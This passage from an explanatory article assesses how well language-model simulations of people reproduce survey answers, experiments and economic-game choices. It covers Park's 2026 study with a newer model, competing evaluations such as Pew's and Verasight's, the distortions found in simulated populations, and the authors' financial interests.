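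Bin Tareaf's results show how agreement between a model's runs can give people complete confidence in a wrong answer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray, people cooperate 20 to 50% of the time. Five of the 12 models cooperated practically all the time, with no measurable variation across 30 runs.

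Changing the simulator can expose some errors that rerunning the same simulation cannot. Listing the two options in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Eight of 71 comparisons that changed only the presentation in this way showed a significant shift in behaviour. A result that holds across such changes is more credible, although every version may still share a bias.

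Park's idea of counting whole runs does avoid another mistake, treating each agent in a run as separate evidence. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a model private briefings and had them discuss a public budget for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that wrote a similar amount alone also shifted, and the extra effect of partners was not statistically significant, so much of the change may come from the accumulating text. Across 168 runs with six models, the average effect of discussion was positive for every model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation. A client who simulates 10,000 agents talking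 to each other cannot claim the margin of error of a 10,000-person survey.

Park told Latent Space that research on universal basic income shows the value of simulation, because a trial can take five years and $40 million to produce one finding, while a simulation can run many times instantly. But unlike a trial, a simulation provides no new observations of people receiving money, no matter how many times it runs. Its value depends on how strong the earlier evidence is that the agents respond to income as people do.

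### The right total from the wrong people

Comparing the overall result with real data is necessary but may not be enough. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models. In each round, about 600 players in a network chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The nine models behaved very differently from one another, so the team continued with the one whose cooperation rate was closest to the human data.

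That model reproduced the general shape of the human results, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. It also matched the finding that cooperation was similar on a regular grid and a more uneven network. Because the team had chosen the model for its fit on the grid, its agreement with the grid results is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

The individual agents were less realistic. On the grid, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among the agents, so the simulation had too few very generous or very selfish players. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' latest choices. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the ups and downs on the fixed networks more lifelike but did not correct those responses.

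Such a simulation might describe the experiment it was matched to well enough. It is riskier as a guide to a new policy, because a policy that changes how neighbours treat each other would work through the responses that the agents get wrong. Park plans to show users the steps that lead to an outcome, which makes the problem more serious because the steps could be wrong even when the outcome is right.

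Games at least have fixed rules and human results to compare with. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) distinguishes structured settings such as games from looser ones, in which social patterns emerge from open-ended interaction. Climate negotiations and failing democracies belong mostly to the looser kind. There are few past cases to check a simulation of them against, and a language model's training data probably includes accounts of all of those cases.

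## What the tests of 2026 showed

Simulations are easier to check against surveys than against a failing democracy, because researchers can put the same questions to real people. The most favourable result of 2026 was in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that simulations can sometimes predict how people will respond to an intervention new to the model, but also that simulations exaggerate effects. The paper is not fully independent of Park's work, since Robb Willer is an author of both and holds equity in Simile.

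Other teams found more serious problems. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Brucks and colleagues examined "digital twins", another name for agents that represent particular people. They call Park's 85% result encouraging but describe five distortions. Twins can resemble a generic person more than the individual they represent, lean towards stereotypes, represent some social groups less accurately than others, show a political slant, and behave more rationally than people do.

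In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially that of Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Chapekis and colleagues add that the twins exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors would follow if, for example, almost every simulated Republican gave the typical Republican answer.

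In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight reports that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in whether simulations can replace them. THESEUS's simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents all drifted towards an even split, whereas Pew's groups were too far apart, so a client cannot apply one standard correction to every simulator. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

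A simulation can match the average answer to every question and still contain people who don't resemble the real respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how far each real respondent's answers to 100 questions were from those of the most similar simulated person. They compared this with the distance to the most similar other real respondent, concentrating on the people whom the simulation matched worst. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample is as good as another sample of real people, and higher scores are worse. On a survey of social and political values, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real distribution did better, at 1.16, and a standard statistical model that also linked pairs of questions scored 1.04.

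Those two methods had an advantage because they used the real answers. The language models received only demographic traits and a few of the simulated person's earlier answers, the kind of thin description Park had already rejected. The 2026 version of his study tests whether fuller information corrects such faults.

### Park's study with a newer model

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published new results for the same 1,052 Americans, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o. The interviews and survey answers still date from 2024. The team compared agents given different information about each person, but never the answer they had to predict. The table shows the results on 150 GSS questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

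| Source of the predicted answers | Matches the person's answer | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
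| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The top row involves no simulation. It gives everyone the same answer to each question, and still reaches 0.75 on the normalized scale that produced Park's 85%. A score of 0.92 therefore sounds closer to perfect than it is. Measured from the commonest answer, the best agents cover about two-thirds of the distance to retest agreement:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

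A model given a person's age, gender, race and politics did about one percentage point better than one that treated everyone alike, while a model given an interview with the person, as in Park's method, did ten points better. This strongly supports his argument that simulations need detailed information about real people.

Researchers can guess the most common answer to a question only once they have data on that question. The same limit applies to another method in the study, a conventional statistical one called gradient-boosted decision trees, which reached 72.6% from demographics and survey answers. It had learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Claude did as well without those answers, so a language model's advantage lies in questions that nobody has asked yet.

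If a question has already been asked, an old survey can predict the answers better than a simulation. On 132 questions, the team compared participants' real answers with the simulated ones and with those from the public 2022 GSS, a two-year-old survey of different people. The average total variation distance from the real distribution of answers, where smaller means closer, was 0.071 for the GSS, 0.106 for the agents with interviews and surveys, and 0.244 for demographic simulations. On average, the agents with interviews and surveys met Park's threshold of 0.15, and the demographic simulations did not.

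### Surveys, interviews and cost

Survey answers now work as well as interviews, probably more because of changes in how the team built or scored the survey agents than because of the new model. Even in the paper's reanalysis of the GPT-4o agents, interviews lead by less than a percentage point.

Interviews helped most with questions about people's background, work and religion, while survey answers helped most with attitudes, such as confidence in institutions and views on gender and family. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

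Deleting 80% of each interview again reduced accuracy only slightly, from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is encouraging for Simile's much shorter sessions, although the scattered parts that remain of a two-hour conversation probably cover more subjects than a short interview would.

Once an agent had been built from interview and survey data, each of its answers cost less than a cent at list prices, compared with about 12 cents for an answer from a participant in the second round. But participants received $60 for the first round. If that round's only purpose were to build agents, a client would have to ask each agent about 550 questions to recover the payment. Park and colleagues therefore recommend detailed interviews for simulations that will serve many purposes, and warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for questions about exercise.

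### Eight distortions

The team also measured eight ways a simulated group can misrepresent the real one, drawn from earlier research, including work by Peng and colleagues. In the table, "detailed agents" are those with both interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | Demographic agents | Detailed agents | Real people | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers are too high or low (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
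| Answers vary too little (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Too many or too few people choose each option (steps along the scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers to different questions are too closely linked (average correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| A single dimension explains too much of people's attitudes (share of variance) | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Attitudes follow political ideology too closely (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
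| Experiments have too large an effect (multiple of the real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Choices in economic games are too rational (score) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Detailed information roughly halved seven of the eight distortions but did not reduce the eighth, and none disappeared. The median reduction was 53.5%. Simulated populations still overstate the links between attitudes, which matters for anyone studying politics. A simulated person's view on guns predicts their view on abortion too strongly, so the country looks more neatly divided into camps than it is.

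Peng and colleagues had complained that digital twins resemble a generic person. The detailed agents had less of this problem. In a test with 200 participants, simulations based on demographics agreed with an agent given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations that also used interviews and surveys agreed with the uninformed agent 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. The detailed agents also showed almost no overall shift to the left or right.

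Results on the gaps in accuracy between groups were mixed. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 percentage points when the simulations used demographics to 5.2 when they used interviews and surveys, which matches the gap in how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. Interviews alone did not reduce the political gap significantly, and they doubled the gap between racial groups from 1.8 to 3.6 points, although they had narrowed it in the GPT-4o results.

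The exaggerated effects would do the most harm to someone planning an experiment. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect inflated 4.9 times makes the planned experiment about 24 times too small (4.9² ≈ 24). Suppose a message really changes attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, detecting this reliably takes about 400 people in each group. If agents put the effect at 0.98, the same rule would give 17 people in each group, and an experiment of that size would miss the real effect about nine times out of ten.

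The agents were more useful for ranking effects. Across the five experiments, the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92 for the detailed agents, though five data points are too few to give much confidence in that figure. In the study on dehumanising descriptions, there was no significant effect among the human participants or the detailed agents, but there was one among the demographic agents.

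### Choices with money at stake

The economic games again showed no benefit from knowing more about the participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.27, and the detailed agents missed by 0.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park's 85% figure cannot apply to behaviour like this, because the agents did no better than predicting the same choice for everyone.

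Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. They propose asking people how they would divide hypothetical sums of money, or adding records of their behaviour, such as everyday computer use. The second idea, which the 2026 study did not test, resembles Simile's plan to use behavioural data to close the gap between what people say and what they do.

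### Have the models stopped improving?

Park's own comparison of GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 gives only mixed support to his claim that progress has plateaued. The newer model was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate on the GSS for every kind of agent. That gain counts against a plateau, since for the detailed agents it closed about 40% of the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy and people's consistency when retested.

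Much of the gain may come from consistency. GPT-4o interview agents repeated their answers only 79% of the time when asked the same questions again, while Claude's agents were far more consistent. When the team corrected for random variation in both the agents and the people, the two models were indistinguishable on the GSS. A client still benefits from more consistent answers, but might have got some of that benefit by running GPT-4o several times and taking its most frequent answer.

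On other measures, the newer model was no better or was worse. Accuracy in the economic games barely changed. Interview agents inflated experimental effects by a median factor of 5.2 with Claude, compared with 3.3 with GPT-4o. Demographic agents' answers had 70% of the spread of people's answers with Claude, compared with 94% with GPT-4o. Verasight also found that newer models did not help THESEUS and sometimes made it worse. Park's claim therefore holds better for group-level patterns and behaviour than for individual survey answers, though two models from different companies are not enough to establish a trend.

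His proposed remedy, training models on human data, did well. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, scored 69.0% with interviews and surveys. After training on other participants' data, it reached 75.2%, ahead of Claude, and closed a median of 69.3% of the distortion gaps. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%. However, the model had been trained on the questions in the test, and the training did not fix its performance in the games. The study does not show whether the training would help with unfamiliar questions, which Simile's clients would need to know. Park and colleagues warn that such training can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data.

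### Limits and competing interests

The paper lists several other limits. All the interviews and surveys were in English. The five experiments had effects that a sample of 1,000 people could be expected to detect, so the study provides little evidence about small effects, and effects within small subgroups need further testing. The main results depend on one closed model, whose behaviour may change between versions. The team registered its core measures before collecting the data, but it did not register the distortion measures, the trained models or the agents with survey answers, and the most impressive results are among these unregistered parts.

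Park and colleagues write that their findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations". They recommend using simulation to explore questions and study designs before collecting more human data. Anyone who needs the size of an effect, a result for a subgroup or the distribution of answers should first check that the agents get that quantity right. Pew Research Center argues that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think, an objection that better accuracy would not remove.

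Five of the paper's authors have a financial interest in simulation. They are Willer, the Simile founders Park, Liang and Bernstein, and Jonne Kamphorst, who co-founded another company that simulates populations. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Outsiders can check much of the analysis because the code and combined results are public, but the transcripts are private, so they cannot freely rebuild the agents.

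### From surveys to policies

For *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), Das, Leduc and Guha built 3,200 agents from a Canadian survey of adult skills and had them rate 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. The agents put 99.5% of their support ratings in the upper half of the scale, but only 35.9% of their effectiveness ratings. The near-unanimous support could reflect the strategy's appeal, or the agreeableness that Park had already seen in Smallville. The ratings don't measure the policies' effects, and the study had no real outcomes to compare them with. Das and colleagues say the ratings are not estimates of Canadian public opinion either.

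Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with the results of 14 races. Their typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This tested how well the simulations predicted votes, but not whether they could predict how a policy would affect people.

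Neither Park's 2026 study nor the Canadian one checks a simulated response to a policy against the policy's real effect. Canada's strategy, which the government released only in June 2026, could provide such a test. It promises free AI training for everyone. Agents based on adults who had never used a digital device rarely expected to benefit from the strategy's policies. Only 12.3% of their ratings were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 63.4% for agents based on frequent users. Enrolment records and follow-up surveys could eventually show whether the agents were right.
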